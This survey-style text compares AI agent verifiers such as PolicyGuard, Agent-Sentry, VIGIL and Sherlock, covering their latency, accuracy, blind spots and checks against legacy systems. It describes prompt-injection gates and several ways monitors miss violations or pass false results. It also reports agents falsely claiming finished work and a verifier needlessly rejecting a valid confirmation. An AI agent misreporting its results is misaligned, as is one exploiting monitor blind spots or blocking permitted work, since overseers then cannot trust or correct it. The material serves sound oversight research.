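Two other studies timed gates in different ways. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to check tool calls and measured it on AgentDojo, a set of tasks for tool-using agents. *POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) gave an ordinary large model a company's policy and the full conversation, and had it check only writes. The study used tau2-bench, as Im did, and ran each of the 50 airline tasks four times.

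In the table, 4B means a model has 4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the model. LlamaGuard-3-8B and ShieldAgent-THU are existing safety models that the researchers ran for comparison.

| Verifier | Model | Where it ran | What the researchers timed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Sentry | 4B | One NVIDIA A40 | One check | 1.57 s |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 8B | One NVIDIA A40 | One check | 0.15 s |
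| StepGuard | 4B | Same set-up as ShieldAgent-THU | One check; all checks in a task | 0.60 s; 2.53 s |
| ShieldAgent-THU | 7B | Same set-up as StepGuard | One check; all checks in a task | 0.90 s; 5.25 s |
| PolicyGuard | GPT 5.4 | Provider's servers | Everything checking added to a task | 13.0 s |
| PolicyGuard | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Provider's servers | Everything checking added to a task | 19.1 s |
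| PolicyGuard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Provider's servers | Everything checking added to a task | 44.8 s |

The times in this table for StepGuard and for PolicyGuard with GPT 5.4 measure different things. StepGuard's 2.53 seconds cover only the time its model spent on checks, while PolicyGuard's 13.0 seconds also include the conversation after a rejection, in which a simulated customer answered the agent's questions. The tasks and agents were different too, so we can't conclude from these times that StepGuard is about five times as fast.

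Even the times for a single check are hard to compare. Safety Sentry and StepGuard both use 4B models from the Qwen family. Safety Sentry generated an average of 78 tokens per check at about 20 milliseconds per token, while StepGuard generated 195.5 at about 3 milliseconds per token. Because the models are the same size, this sixfold difference in speed probably comes more from hardware, serving software and input length than from the design of the verifier. A company that ran both on its own machines could find a much smaller gap, or even the opposite order.

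Percentages can also mislead when their denominators differ. Safety Sentry's check takes 42% as long as the agent's own step, while StepGuard's checks account for 7.24% of the total task time, which includes the checks themselves. Calculated the same way as StepGuard's, Safety Sentry's share would be about 30%.

The remaining gap is partly due to the agents' speed, since a check of the same length takes up a smaller share of the total time when the agent is slower. StepGuard's 7.24% implies that an AgentDojo task took about 35 seconds in total, with nearly 8 seconds of other work for every check. If StepGuard's 0.6-second check had followed Safety Sentry's 3.75-second agent steps, its share would have been about 14%.

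Changing the model that runs a verifier can affect the delay as much as changing the verifier itself. When the smaller GPT 5.4-mini checked the GPT 5.4 agent's writes, PolicyGuard's median check fell from 7.9 seconds to 2.6. The average task took 32.8 seconds, compared with 32.4 without checks. At 1.08 checks per task, checking should have added nearly 3 seconds, so the agent's own work must have taken slightly less time in those runs. Differences of a few seconds in total task time can therefore come from ordinary variation between runs.

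### Where the time goes

A verifier first has to read its evidence. For each proposed write, PolicyGuard's model reads the airline's policy, a checklist for that write and the conversation so far. Kang and colleagues took their measurements without prefix caching, which lets a model reuse its work on text it has already read.

A gate that checks every step rereads the earlier steps each time, so it may be fast early in a run but slow down as the record grows. Suppose each step adds the same amount of text. The gate reads one step's worth at the first check, two at the second, and 20 at the twentieth. Over 20 checks, that totals 210 steps' worth of text, compared with 20 for a single check on the finished run.

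Longer answers also take more time, because a language model writes one token at a time. LlamaGuard-3-8B took 0.15 seconds to write a three-token answer that gave only its judgment of whether an action was safe. Safety Sentry took ten times as long, but it also gave a reason and, when it returned "ask", a question for the user. It wrote 26 times as many tokens, which suggests that part of every call goes to work that doesn't depend on the answer's length, such as reading the input. The models differ in size, so this comparison can't show how long that work takes.

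If several verifiers check the same action one after another, their times add up. If they work in parallel and a decision requires all their verdicts, the agent waits for the slowest one. Verifiers that take 1, 2 and 8 seconds would add 11 seconds in sequence and 8 seconds in parallel, so one slow verifier can make a panel slow even if the others are fast.

### What a rejection adds

PolicyGuard's results show how much of the delay is caused by something other than a normal check. In each row, the same model is both agent and verifier, and the costs are for 200 runs.

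| Model | Task without checks | Added time | Checks per task | Median time of a passed check | Added time divided by checks | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 32.4 s | 13.0 s (40%) | 1.27 | 7.9 s | 10.2 s | $2.25 (21%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.7 s | 19.1 s (49%) | 1.30 | 11.3 s | 14.7 s | $3.19 (7%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.5 s | 44.8 s (66%) | 1.58 | 19.2 s | 28.4 s | $1.38 (7%) |

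On average, a check added 30% to 48% more time than its median duration. Some of the difference comes from unusually slow checks, which raise the average but not the median. The rest comes from the additional conversation after a rejection. The published figures don't separate the two because the researchers couldn't time rejected checks individually.

PolicyGuard blocked 44% of the writes that the GPT 5.4 agent proposed, 37% with Sonnet and 58% with Gemini. On tasks that called for a write, checking added 1.7 to 3.8 turns to a conversation of about 20. Some of these turns were unnecessary. In one run, the Gemini verifier rejected a customer's clear confirmation because the customer had not replied with just the word "yes".

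These turns could take far longer in a live service. In the tests, a language model played the customer and answered promptly. A real customer asked to confirm a change again might have left to do something else.

A check that costs almost nothing to run can still make a task more expensive if it causes the agent to retry. Kang and colleagues compared PolicyGuard with ToolGuard, a set of checks written as code that examine the details of a proposed write without access to the conversation. ToolGuard makes no model calls, but with Sonnet it added $11.69 to the cost of 200 runs, while PolicyGuard added $3.19. ToolGuard blocked more than twice the share of proposed writes that PolicyGuard did, and its fixed error messages often led the agent to retry without correcting the problem, whereas PolicyGuard named the missing step. With GPT 5.4, which is cheaper to run, ToolGuard added $0.84 and PolicyGuard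 added $2.25.

The choice of verifier can also change how many checks a task needs. ShieldAgent-THU took about 50% longer than StepGuard per call, but more than twice as long per task. The agent made 5.86 calls per task with ShieldAgent-THU and 4.22 with StepGuard. Some of the extra calls may have been retries.

PolicyGuard adds about one cent per run, while Sauron's outcome check costs about $3. The two sets of tasks are too different for a direct price comparison, but the gap shows that a budget based on gates would be far too small for thorough checks on finished work.

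### Slow cases

The average check time doesn't show how many runs include a slow check, and those are the runs customers are most likely to complain about. Suppose 95% of checks take one second and the other 5% take ten, for an average of 1.45 seconds. If slow checks occur independently, 5% of runs with a single check at the end include a slow one, compared with 64% of runs with 20 checks. Running three such verifiers in parallel at each of the 20 steps raises the figure to 95%.

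Repeated rejections also slow some runs. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes TRIAD, a system in which a 9B verifier model can send a proposed action back to the agent for revision up to three times. If the third revision still needs changes according to the verifier, the run ends.

In tests with 12,075 rounds of checking, the verifier asked for a revision 1,885 times. One revision settled 93.4% of these cases, a second settled another 4.1%, and 2.5% reached the limit. The tasks contained planted malicious instructions, so revisions were probably more common than in everyday work.

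Safety Sentry's timings give a rough idea of how long a user would wait at each step. A step that passes at once would take 5.3 seconds, including the check, and a step with one revision would take 10.6 seconds. A step that reached TRIAD's limit would need four proposals and three checks, taking 19.7 seconds, and the run would then stop without carrying out the action.

The length of the verifier's answer also varies. TRIAD's verifier can write up to 512 tokens. At the speeds calculated above for Safety Sentry and StepGuard, an answer of that length would take 1.6 to 10 seconds. TRIAD's larger model could be slower.

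A company that sets a time limit on checks must decide what happens when a check exceeds it. If the action proceeds anyway, nobody has checked it, but if the action is blocked, a slow server can cause a false fail. To choose a sensible limit, the company needs to know how long the slowest 5% or 1% of checks take. The published timings don't include this, since those for Safety Sentry and StepGuard are averages, and those for PolicyGuard are a median for passed checks and an average for whole tasks.

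Averages are also misleading when only some tasks are delayed. About half of PolicyGuard's airline tasks required a write, and these accounted for most of the delay. If they had accounted for all of it, the 13.0-second average with GPT 5.4 would work out to 25 seconds per write task and none for the rest.

### When a person has to decide

Waiting for a person to answer can easily take longer than all the automatic checks combined. Safety Sentry returned "ask" for about 5% of the test steps it should have let through. If that rate applied to a run of 20 safe steps, the user would receive one unnecessary question on average, and 64% of runs would contain at least one. An answer after 30 seconds would take about as long as all 20 checks, and a user who was in a meeting could delay the run for an hour.

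The rate of unnecessary questions was higher, at 16% of safe steps, on an email service that was not in Safety Sentry's training. Frequent questions can also weaken the check, because people who see too many alerts start to approve them without reading them. Chen and colleagues mention this as a reason for their design. The check then still adds delay but no longer provides much protection.

A verifier that gives only a verdict, like LlamaGuard, saves 1.4 seconds per check over one that also writes its reasons, or 28 seconds over 20 steps. But a person who receives a bare verdict has to read the record to find the problem. If one verdict per run goes to a person and a written reason saves that person more than 28 seconds, the slower verifier gives the shorter total wait. The latency test included no human reviewers, so it can't show how often this would happen.

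Human review of finished outcomes can be slower because reviewers may have a queue. If three verifiers split on 48% of runs, as in the earlier example, and every split waited ten minutes for a reviewer, the average delay would be 4.8 minutes per run. About half of customers would wait the full ten minutes, and the rest would not wait for a reviewer.

Delay can also make a verdict wrong. Suppose the hotel allows free cancellation until 6:00 pm, and the gate asks the traveller for confirmation at 5:50. If the traveller approves at 6:20, the agent has permission to cancel, but cancelling now costs 80 euros. The agent would have to read the terms again before acting, and the gate would have to check the cancellation again.

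## How can the delay be reduced, and at what cost?

Most of the added delay is the time a model takes to read a record and write a verdict. A team can call the model only for doubtful actions, do some of the model's work in advance, have it write less, or let the agent continue while the model runs. Each method changes which errors go undetected as well as how long the agent waits.

### Calling a model only for doubtful actions

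Sequeira and Iqbal (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, describe a gate against prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read. The gate records where each value in a proposed action came from, such as the user's request, the company's own data or a page that outsiders can edit. It then works in three layers:

1. A small classifier, trained on past runs, estimates the probability that the action is malicious. The action proceeds if the probability is below 0.33 and stops if it is 0.66 or higher.
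2. For actions in between, a lookup compares values such as recipients and account numbers with those in earlier legitimate runs, and checks their sources.
3. If the action is still in doubt, an LLM judge compares it with the user's request.

In tests, the classifier settled 96.1% of actions, the lookup 0.8% and the judge 3.1%. A judge call takes 1.2 seconds and an average run contains two actions, so sending every action to the judge would add 2.40 seconds per run. The layered gate added 0.073 seconds on average. If actions that need the judge occur independently, about 6% of runs wait for it and the rest have almost no delay.

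The reduction in delay depends on the task. The gate sent the judge 1.0% of banking actions but 15.0% of shopping actions, where agents often have good reason to copy values from product pages. A second version of the gate replaced the classifier with simpler rules and sent 31.0% of actions to the judge, which would add about 0.74 seconds per run.

When the classifier makes a wrong final decision on an action, no later layer checks it. The full gate blocked 3.6% of legitimate runs and let through 3.2% of attacks, while the judge alone blocked 2.0% and let through 4.6%. The full gate was faster and caught slightly more attacks, but it blocked nearly twice as many legitimate runs. Sequeira and Iqbal also tested the first two layers without the judge, but those results imply more blocked legitimate runs than the full gate had, so we can't use them to tell how many of the errors came from the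 classifier.

Wrong blocks became far more common on unfamiliar tasks. The gate blocked 35.6% of legitimate runs on two public benchmarks that the classifier had not seen in training. Many of these tasks required the agent to take an account number from a file, which looks much like an attack. Sequeira and Iqbal expect unfamiliar actions to reach the judge as doubtful cases, but that did not prevent the increase in wrong blocks.

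Agent-Sentry would probably pass the hotel cancellation with the 80-euro fee, because the booking number comes from the traveller's own account and the agent takes the same steps as in a good run. Sequeira and Iqbal designed the gate to catch actions planted by outsiders, and they exclude ambiguous requests such as "pay the bill" when there are several invoices. We therefore can't use Agent-Sentry's speed to estimate how quickly a gate could check whether an agent followed its instruction.

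### Turning instructions into rules in advance

*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checks whether agents obey the written rules in skills, which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools that companies publish for agents. A rule might require the agent to validate an archive before deleting the original files. VIGIL first converts the agent's tool calls into a list of events, each with an action, named values, a success or failure status, and an output. A language model then translates the written rules into a small formal language, and a logic solver tests whether the events contradict any of the rules.

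The formal language can forbid an action, or require one action before or after another. For the traveller's request, a rule could read:

cancel booking x only after reading terms for booking x that show a fee of 0

The shared x matters because an agent that read Saturday's terms and cancelled Friday's booking would break the rule.

VIGIL took 4.38 seconds per run on average. The model's translation of the rules took 4.05 seconds (92.5%), converting the tool calls took 0.063 seconds, and the solver took 0.27 seconds. Li and colleagues suggest storing the translated rules for each skill, which would leave about 0.33 seconds. But they timed one pass over each run, and a gate that repeated this shorter pass before each of 20 actions could take up to 6.7 seconds in total. Reusing the rules may also be difficult, because the model translates them using the names of actions and values in the current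 run, which may differ in another run.

Storing translations works well for standing rules, such as a company's cancellation policy. But the traveller's sentence is new, so a model would have to translate it during the run.

On 152 runs, VIGIL caught 69 of 72 violations and raised 8 false alarms on 80 good runs. An LLM judge that read the whole record caught 48 of the violations and raised 5 false alarms. The selection of runs favoured VIGIL because Li and colleagues kept a violation only if they could identify both the broken rule and the responsible events in the record.

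They also left out instructions that describe only task success, a user's preferences or general quality. For example, no event in the record shows that the agent obeyed "Find me a quiet hotel." When VIGIL can't connect a rule to the events, it reports the rule as unsupported, and a team could then send it to a judge or a person.

A rule that compiles wrongly is harder to notice. One skill restricted bulk changes to a calendar, but the translation dropped the word "bulk", so VIGIL raised an alarm when the agent moved a single appointment. If a team stored that rule, the same false alarm would recur until somebody corrected the rule. VIGIL also can't check what happens inside scripts. In one run, a script created an unencrypted archive and immediately deleted the source file. VIGIL missed this because the record showed only that the agent had run the script.

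The hotel rule works if the fee is a number in a tool's output. If the terms are "free until two days before arrival, except during trade fairs", a model has to interpret them during the run, and much of the delay returns.

### Reading a probability instead of a written verdict

When code can't decide whether a condition is met, a model can answer it as a yes-or-no question. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes JevAct, a gate that checks an agent's writes and hand-offs. A hand-off is when the agent gives up or transfers the customer to a person. Beforehand, a language model turns the company's policy into questions, a rule that combines the answers, and code for dates and sums. The airline policy produced 86 questions about six kinds of write. The researchers dropped 17 that signalled violations too often.

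During a run, a model called Kev reads the evidence once for all the questions and returns a probability for each possible answer, without generating text. JevAct treats an answer as "no" only if the probability of "yes" is 0.05 or lower. If a write fails the check, the agent receives the reasons and can revise the write up to twice. After a second rejection, the next proposal goes ahead unchecked, which limits the delay but can let a bad write through.

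Kev's largest version has 27 billion parameters and took 2.72 seconds per request. The ordinary model on which it is based took 4.02 seconds to write its answers. The saving is only about a third because both models have to read the same long input. Smaller versions of Kev are faster, but they caught fewer errors when the researchers replayed 260 airline writes:

| Version of Kev | Time per request | Wrong writes caught, of 101 | Correct writes flagged, of 159 |
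|---|---|---|---|
| 27B | 2.72 s | 32 | 2 |
| 9B | 1.22 s | 10 | 1 |
| 0.8B | 0.53 s | 0 | 0 |

The researchers had set the 0.05 threshold for the largest version. At their best thresholds, the 9B version would have caught 18 wrong writes and the 0.8B version would have caught 9. Even the 27B version missed 69. According to the paper, 42 of the 101 wrong writes failed none of the questions. The questions cover the company's policy, not the customer's request, so an agent may cancel the wrong booking and still comply with the policy.

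The effect on agents' success varied by domain. BFCL is a set of function-calling tasks with no written policy, so JevAct used two general checks there.

| Tasks | Agents tested | Tasks solved at least once in three runs | Tasks solved in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom support | 8 | Up for all 8 | Up for all 8 |
| Airline service | 6 | Up for 4, unchanged for 1, down for 1 | Up for 4, down for 2 |
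| BFCL | 9 | Up for 4, down for 5 | Up for all 9, by 0.1 to 9.6 points |

Claude Opus 4.6 solved 80.7% of the telecom tasks in all three runs with JevAct and 39.5% without it. The hand-off check may explain much of this gain, since agents often gave up on those tasks too early. But the gain disappeared when the researchers used gpt-oss-120b instead of GPT-4.1 to play the customer.

The code checks alone produced much of the improvement on the airline tasks. With GPT-4.1 as the agent and one attempt per task, success was 50% without JevAct, 68% with only the code checks, 57% with only Kev's questions and 72% with both. The difference between 68% and 72% is only two of the 50 tasks. Like Im's write rule, the code checks make no model calls during the run, so a team that wants to limit delay could start with them.

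*Think Before You Act* leaves measurements of end-to-end delay to future work. The time added by rejections could easily exceed the 1.3 seconds saved per request. On telecom tasks, JevAct rejected an average of 1.44 of GPT-4.1's proposals per run, and the agent had to replace each one.

### Working ahead while the check runs

The agent can also continue before the verdict arrives. *Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to tasks that a planner has divided into steps, where each step's output passes to later ones. The system first selects which steps to verify, taking the last step, then the first, then the others in order of how many inputs they combine, until it reaches the budget.

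Ro and colleagues based this order on faults they planted in more than 100 workflows. They changed a step's instructions, removed its context or replaced its output, then measured the damage to the final result. Faults in the last step did the most harm because no later step could correct them. Faults in the first step did the second most, since a misunderstanding there can spread through the whole task.

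Sherlock then runs each selected check in the background:

1. When a step finishes, its verifier starts, and the next steps begin at once with the unverified output.
2. If the verifier keeps the output, or changes it only slightly, the later results stand.
3. If the verifier changes it substantially, Sherlock rolls back. It discards every result that depended on the old output and runs those steps again with the corrected one.

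Sherlock works ahead only on steps that it expects to finish before the verdict. If m is the probability that the verifier agrees with the output, the expected waste is

(1 − m) × (cost of the steps run ahead + cost of checking them)

Suppose a check takes 6 seconds, the next two steps take 2.5 seconds each and need no checks, and the verifier agrees 80% of the time (m = 0.8). If the agent waits for the verdict, the check and the two steps take 11 seconds. If it works ahead, they take 6 seconds when the verifier agrees and 11 when it doesn't, for an average of 7. The system wastes 5 seconds of computing in a fifth of cases, or 1 second per check on average.

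The verifiers often returned the original output unchanged in more than 60% to 80% of cases, but for some verifiers this rate fell to 10–13% on tasks that involved tools. At those lower rates, an agent that worked ahead without waiting for the verifier would waste most of that work unless the verifier's changes were minor.

The table shows how much time Sherlock saved on average compared with waiting for each check:

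| Test tasks | Reduction in time until all steps have run | Reduction in time until the result is verified |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (CoTCollection) | 51.4% | 21.9% |
| Mathematics (OMEGA) | 53.4% | 30.6% |
| Code (LiveCodeBench) | 62.9% | 48.7% |

The last column is the relevant one for a user who needs a verified result. Slow cases may gain less. At the 99th percentile on the mathematics tasks, the time to a verified result fell by only 5.5%.

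Deciding whether to roll back can also introduce errors. For ordinary text and tool use, Sherlock measures how many words the old and new outputs share in the same order, which takes under 0.05 seconds, compared with 2 to 3 seconds for a model call. But if the verifier corrected "Cancelling this booking is free of charge" to "Cancelling this booking is not free of charge", the two sentences would score about 0.93 out of 1 on such a measure, and Sherlock could keep the later steps even though the meaning had reversed. The measure did not work for code or mathematics, so for those tasks Ro and colleagues always roll back when the verifier changes the output.

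### Writes that nobody can undo

Rollback works in these tests because the steps produce text, code and calculations that the system can discard. In the hotel case, suppose the agent misreads the terms and concludes that cancelling is free. A verifier starts checking that conclusion while the agent cancels the booking. Six seconds later, the verifier finds the 80-euro fee. Sherlock could delete the conclusion and rerun the step, but the hotel has already released the room and charged the traveller.

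The agent could try to book again, but that would be a new write with its own risks. The price may have risen or the hotel may be full, and rebooking would not refund the fee. A message to the traveller is just as hard to undo once they have read it and made other plans.

An agent can still work ahead on steps that change nothing, such as looking up other hotels or drafting the message. It has to wait for the verdict before it cancels or sends anything. If the cancellation comes right after the step under review, working ahead saves little time.

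Microsoft's Interwhen makes a similar distinction between reversible and irreversible actions. For reversible tool calls, Interwhen runs checks in the background and stops the agent only if a check finds an error, according to Lara and Sharma's *Introducing Interwhen*. They list sending an email, writing to a company's database and moving a robot as examples of actions that may be irreversible.

Interwhen can also check an agent's reasoning before the response is complete. In an offline phase, it generates verifiers from the task's policy (*interwhen*, 2026). In Lara and Sharma's example, one rule requires refunds to go to the original payment method, and a model turns this rule into Python code that a person can review. During the run, Interwhen fills in the customer's details and the agent's current choice. If the agent chooses the wrong card, it receives feedback immediately and can correct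 the choice before finishing its response.

Stopping a mistake early saves the time the agent would have spent building on it. But one version of Interwhen restarts the reasoning when an attempt fails, up to a set number of times, which could add more delay than the early check saves. Interwhen also withholds the answer if verification fails, so a faulty rule could leave a customer without one.

### A worked comparison

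Suppose an agent carries out a 20-step task 1,000 times. Three steps are writes, including the last one. The agent makes one error in each of 100 runs:

- In 50 runs, it proposes a write that is visibly wrong.
- In 30 runs, it makes an earlier mistake, such as reading another booking's terms, that leads to a wrong write but makes the write look right.
- In 20 runs, the problem appears only at the end, such as a cancellation that never reached the hotel's records.

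This example uses invented accuracy figures and assumes that the checks err independently. Each check catches 80% of the errors visible in the steps or results it examines and wrongly rejects 2% of the correct ones. The times come from the previous section: 3.75 seconds for an agent's step, 1.57 seconds for a gate check and 100 seconds for a thorough check of the outcome.

| What the team checks | Delay if every check passes | Errors missed, of 100 | Wrong writes carried out, of 80 | Correct runs with a false rejection |
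|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step, waiting each time | 31.4 s | 36 | 16 | 33% |
| Every step, waiting only at writes | 4.7 s | 36 | 16 | 33% |
| Only the writes | 4.7 s | 60 | 40 | 6% |
| Only the end | 100 s | 20 | 80 | 2% |
| The writes and the end | 104.7 s | 12 | 40 | 8% |

In the second row, checks on reads run in the background. Each takes 1.57 seconds and finishes while the agent spends 3.75 seconds on its next step, so the agent waits only for the three checks on writes. This catches as many errors as waiting at every step, with 85% less delay. It still needs 20 checks per run instead of three, and a third of correct runs have at least one false rejection.

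Of the three simplest choices, checking only the end misses the fewest errors but takes the longest, because the check in this example is thorough. It may be the best choice for a draft report, which the agent can rewrite. For hotel bookings, it would find 64 of the 80 wrong writes, but only after the hotel had carried them out.

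## What changes when the result sits in an older system?

If a hotel keeps its bookings in a system from the 1980s, a verifier may be unable to look one up. A legacy system is an older system still in use whose interface was not designed for agents or model-based checkers. It may be designed for trained staff at a terminal, store each booking as a row of short codes, and have no read-only login. A company that wants an agent to use such a system adds a translation layer, software that converts the system's codes and records into a form a model can read, and back again. The verifier often has to read the result through a translation layer too, so errors in the conversion can make its verdict wrong.

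### From the instruction to the verdict

The traveller's request changes form several times before anyone judges the result, and each change can lose part of its meaning. The codes and times below are invented.

| Stage | In the hotel case | What can be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Cancel my Friday hotel booking if cancelling is free" | What the traveller means by "free", for example if the refund is a voucher |
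| Structured request | Cancel booking 4417, maximum fee 0 | The condition, if the format has no field for a maximum fee |
| System operation | A cancellation joins tonight's queue | The difference between requesting a cancellation and making one |
| Stored record | Code CP while in the queue, XX once cancelled | The time of the request, if the system stores only the time of posting |
| Readable evidence | "Status: cancelled" | The difference between CP and XX, if both become the same word |
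| Verdict | Pass | Any doubt, if the verifier can return only pass or fail |

The time of posting matters if cancelling is free only until 6:00 pm. If the agent cancels at 3:00 pm but the system dates the cancellation 2:00 am the next day, the system may charge the 80-euro fee.

A structured request can also name the wrong target. In *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026) had agents copy files between the storage sites of a live data service. Some agents gave a site's everyday name where the service needed an internal identifier. The service accepted the request and reported no error, but copied nothing to the site. When the researchers gave agents the exact target, the condition for success and the deadline, requests with a wrong target fell from 10 of 56 runs to none.

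### Checking before the nightly batch

Suppose the agent enters the cancellation at 3:00 pm, but the hotel's system applies the day's changes in a batch at 2:00 am. A verifier that checks the booking at 4:00 pm finds it still active and fails the run, although the agent did its job. The same check at 8:00 am the next day would pass it.

Casheekar and Tangirala (2026), in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, reproduced this error on a small scale. They replayed fixed tool calls to a service that acknowledged each write but applied it up to a quarter of a second later. None of the 150 delayed writes counted as successes when they scored each run as soon as it ended, but all 150 did when they waited for the service to finish. They chose the delays themselves, so these figures don't show how common the error is.

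They recommend waiting for the operation to finish, cancelling it and confirming that it can no longer take effect, or reporting the result as unresolved. Withdrawing the hotel request would settle the verdict by undoing the agent's work, so the verifier should wait until morning or return "undetermined".

A delayed write can also spoil the next test. When two of Casheekar and Tangirala's runs shared the service's data, the first run's delayed write changed the second run's score in all 150 pairs. If a team tests agents on a shared copy of an old system, an overnight batch could cancel a booking that the next morning's test needs.

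The delays in Orzechowski and colleagues' service were real. A file had to reach its new site within 30 seconds of the start of the task, and a program separate from the agent checked every 3 seconds. In 56 runs, 37 copies eventually arrived. None had arrived after 10 seconds, so a single check then would have failed every run that later succeeded. After 20 seconds, 15 had arrived, and 33 met the deadline.

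The researchers used the repeated checks as the reference and compared simpler ways of judging the same runs. They did the same for 56 runs in which the agent had to delete a file from every site.

| Basis for the verdict | Late or missing copies passed, of 23 | Timely copies not passed, of 33 | Failed deletions passed, of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | 21 | 9 | 12 |
| No errors from calls or service monitoring | 14 | 1 | 11 |
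| LLM judge that read the trajectory | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| One look at the data when the agent reported | 1 | 0 | 9 |

The judge never passed a failed run, but it also passed none of the 40 successful deletions. A single look at the data almost always gave the right result for copies but passed more than half of the failed deletions. A team therefore has to test a single check on each kind of task before relying on it.

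Most of the agents that wrongly reported a finished copy had looked something up first. In 5 of the 21 cases, the agent took a successfully submitted transfer job as proof that the file had arrived. An agent could make the same mistake with a hotel system that replies "request accepted".

Nineteen of the 56 copies never arrived because the agent never made a valid request, and waiting doesn't help in those cases. For the hotel, the verifier should check in the afternoon that the request is in the queue, and the next morning that the booking is cancelled. If the request is missing from the queue, the agent can still enter it before the batch runs.

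If a verifier mistakes a delay for a failure, the agent may repeat the action, which could mean paying twice. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) warns about such retries and describes checks that can return "unknown" as well as true or false.

Sometimes the outcome doesn't exist yet. *FinalityBench* (Sharma, 2026) simulates a shop whose payment processor, ledger, order system and bank feed receive updates about the same payment at different times. In one case, the payment settles 300 seconds into the simulation, and until then even a query of the true record returns "unknown". The processor and the order system never receive the update, and the bank feed shows the payment at 360 seconds, with the next batch. An agent that trusts the processor and submits the charge again under a new reference charges the customer twice.

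Sharma also built 45 pairs of cases in which all four systems hold matching data for both cases when the agent has to decide. In each pair, one payment later settles and the other fails. A verifier using only those data would have to give both cases the same verdict, so a pass or a fail would be wrong for one of them.

### When "pending" becomes "cancelled"

A translation layer can also cause a false pass. Suppose the hotel's layer translates both CP and XX as "cancelled". The agent enters the request, a verifier reads "cancelled", and the run passes. That night, the batch can't process the request because the booking belongs to a group reservation. The code stays at CP and the room stays booked, but the layer still returns "cancelled" the next morning, so waiting for the batch would not have prevented the error.

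Similar mismatches are common in newer software. Many agents reach tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard in which programs called servers offer tools to a model and describe what they do. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) found that 775 of 2,214 servers (35%) had at least one tool whose description did not match its code. That figure counts servers, not tools, and many of the mismatches might never affect a verdict. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) lists seven reported issues with incompatible field names, layouts or formats, which can cause software to misread a tool's response.

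A model can also misread correctly formatted data by looking in the wrong field. FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health records, allows more than one way to record which medicine a doctor prescribed. In *FHIR-AgentBench* (2025), an agent retrieved the right 77 medication requests but checked only one field for the medicine, so it answered 0 when the correct answer was 1. A verifier that checked only the same field would have confirmed the wrong answer.

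An old system may also do more than its main record shows. *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a routine that saved a request and also contacted other users once it was approved. The coding agent moving the old code to a new system failed to carry over 100 of 331 instructions, often because it overlooked modules next to the main feature. Someone writing a translation layer could overlook such modules too.

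*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that correctly marks an invoice as paid, while an automatic rule in the database adds a notification that nobody approved. A verifier that reads back only the invoice would pass the run. The paper's system, EffectMatch, holds the changes before they become permanent, lists them and compares the list with what the application approved. If it can't establish that the list is complete, it returns "indeterminate". In one test, EffectMatch rejected the wrong result in all 39 combinations of task and fault. But it needs close control over the database, which a company whose agent books rooms at other companies' hotels would not have.

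### Two verifiers, one translation layer

A second verifier doesn't reveal an error in the translation layer if both verifiers read the result through that layer. In a hypothetical example, verifiers A and B read the translated status of 100 bookings the morning after the batch, and verifier C reads the original codes.

| What happened | Runs | A and B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hotel cancelled the booking | 80 | Pass | Pass |
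| The request is stuck in the queue | 10 | Pass | Fail |
| The agent never entered the request | 10 | Fail | Fail |

A and B agree on every run, so their κ is 1, but each passes 10 of the 20 failed runs, a false-pass rate of 50%. C makes no errors, but its κ with A is only 0.62. A team without reference labels might conclude that C was the unreliable verifier, and a majority vote would overrule C on all 10 stuck requests. If the agent also reads through the layer, it will report those cancellations as complete, making the wrong verdict look even better supported.

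A disagreement between separately written programs can expose an error that shared code might hide. For *From Intent to Execution Grant*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote one program to decide whether an agent may carry out an action and another to check the decision. During development, the programs disagreed about a request with an empty target. One treated it as badly formed, and the other as a departure from the user's intent. The researchers then made both programs follow the written specification. The finished programs still share the code that puts requests into a standard form, so the researchers don't claim that the two programs were developed independently.

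A verifier is more useful if its evidence doesn't come through the translation layer. For the hotel, this evidence could be the batch's error report, a confirmation from the hotel or a call to the front desk. If all the evidence has to come through the layer, the layer should return the original code along with the translation, as in "cancelled (CP)". The team can also test the layer by setting up one booking in each status and comparing the translations with what hotel staff understand the codes to mean.

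### A measured translation step

In *Contract-based Agentic Intent Framework for Network Slicing in O-RAN*, Bimo, Lai and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models correctly turned a mobile network operator's requests into policies the network could carry out. O-RAN is a design for radio networks with open, standard interfaces, and a slice is a part of the network set aside for one kind of traffic. A typical request was to reduce a slice's download speed by 20%.

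In the baseline, one model translated each request into a policy and sent it straight to the network. It got 484 of 500 requests right (96.8%). Some of the 16 errors were policies in the wrong format, which software can detect. Others were valid policies that didn't match the request. The network would carry out such a policy, and a state check that compared the network only with the policy would pass the result.

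In the new system, a small model extracts the details of the request. A second agent, which uses a larger model, compares them with the operator's messages and returns any errors for correction. This system got 499 of 500 right (99.8%). It took 11.8 seconds in the one-shot case, compared with 8.5 for the baseline. The two were about equally fast in the two-shot case, and the new system was faster with three or more shots. A second check can save time when it prevents repeated attempts.

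The study doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the second agent, because the new system also used a different model for the translation and a stricter format. The study is analogous to the hotel problem but didn't test a legacy system. The researchers used a simulated radio network, generated the requests, and measured correct translations rather than agreement between verifiers.

Translating a request correctly also doesn't guarantee that the network keeps following it. In one demonstration, an operator asked for a 20% reduction in one slice "in 10 minutes". Two minutes later, the operator asked for a reduction in another slice, and the new policy replaced the first. A verifier that checked only the translations could have passed both requests.

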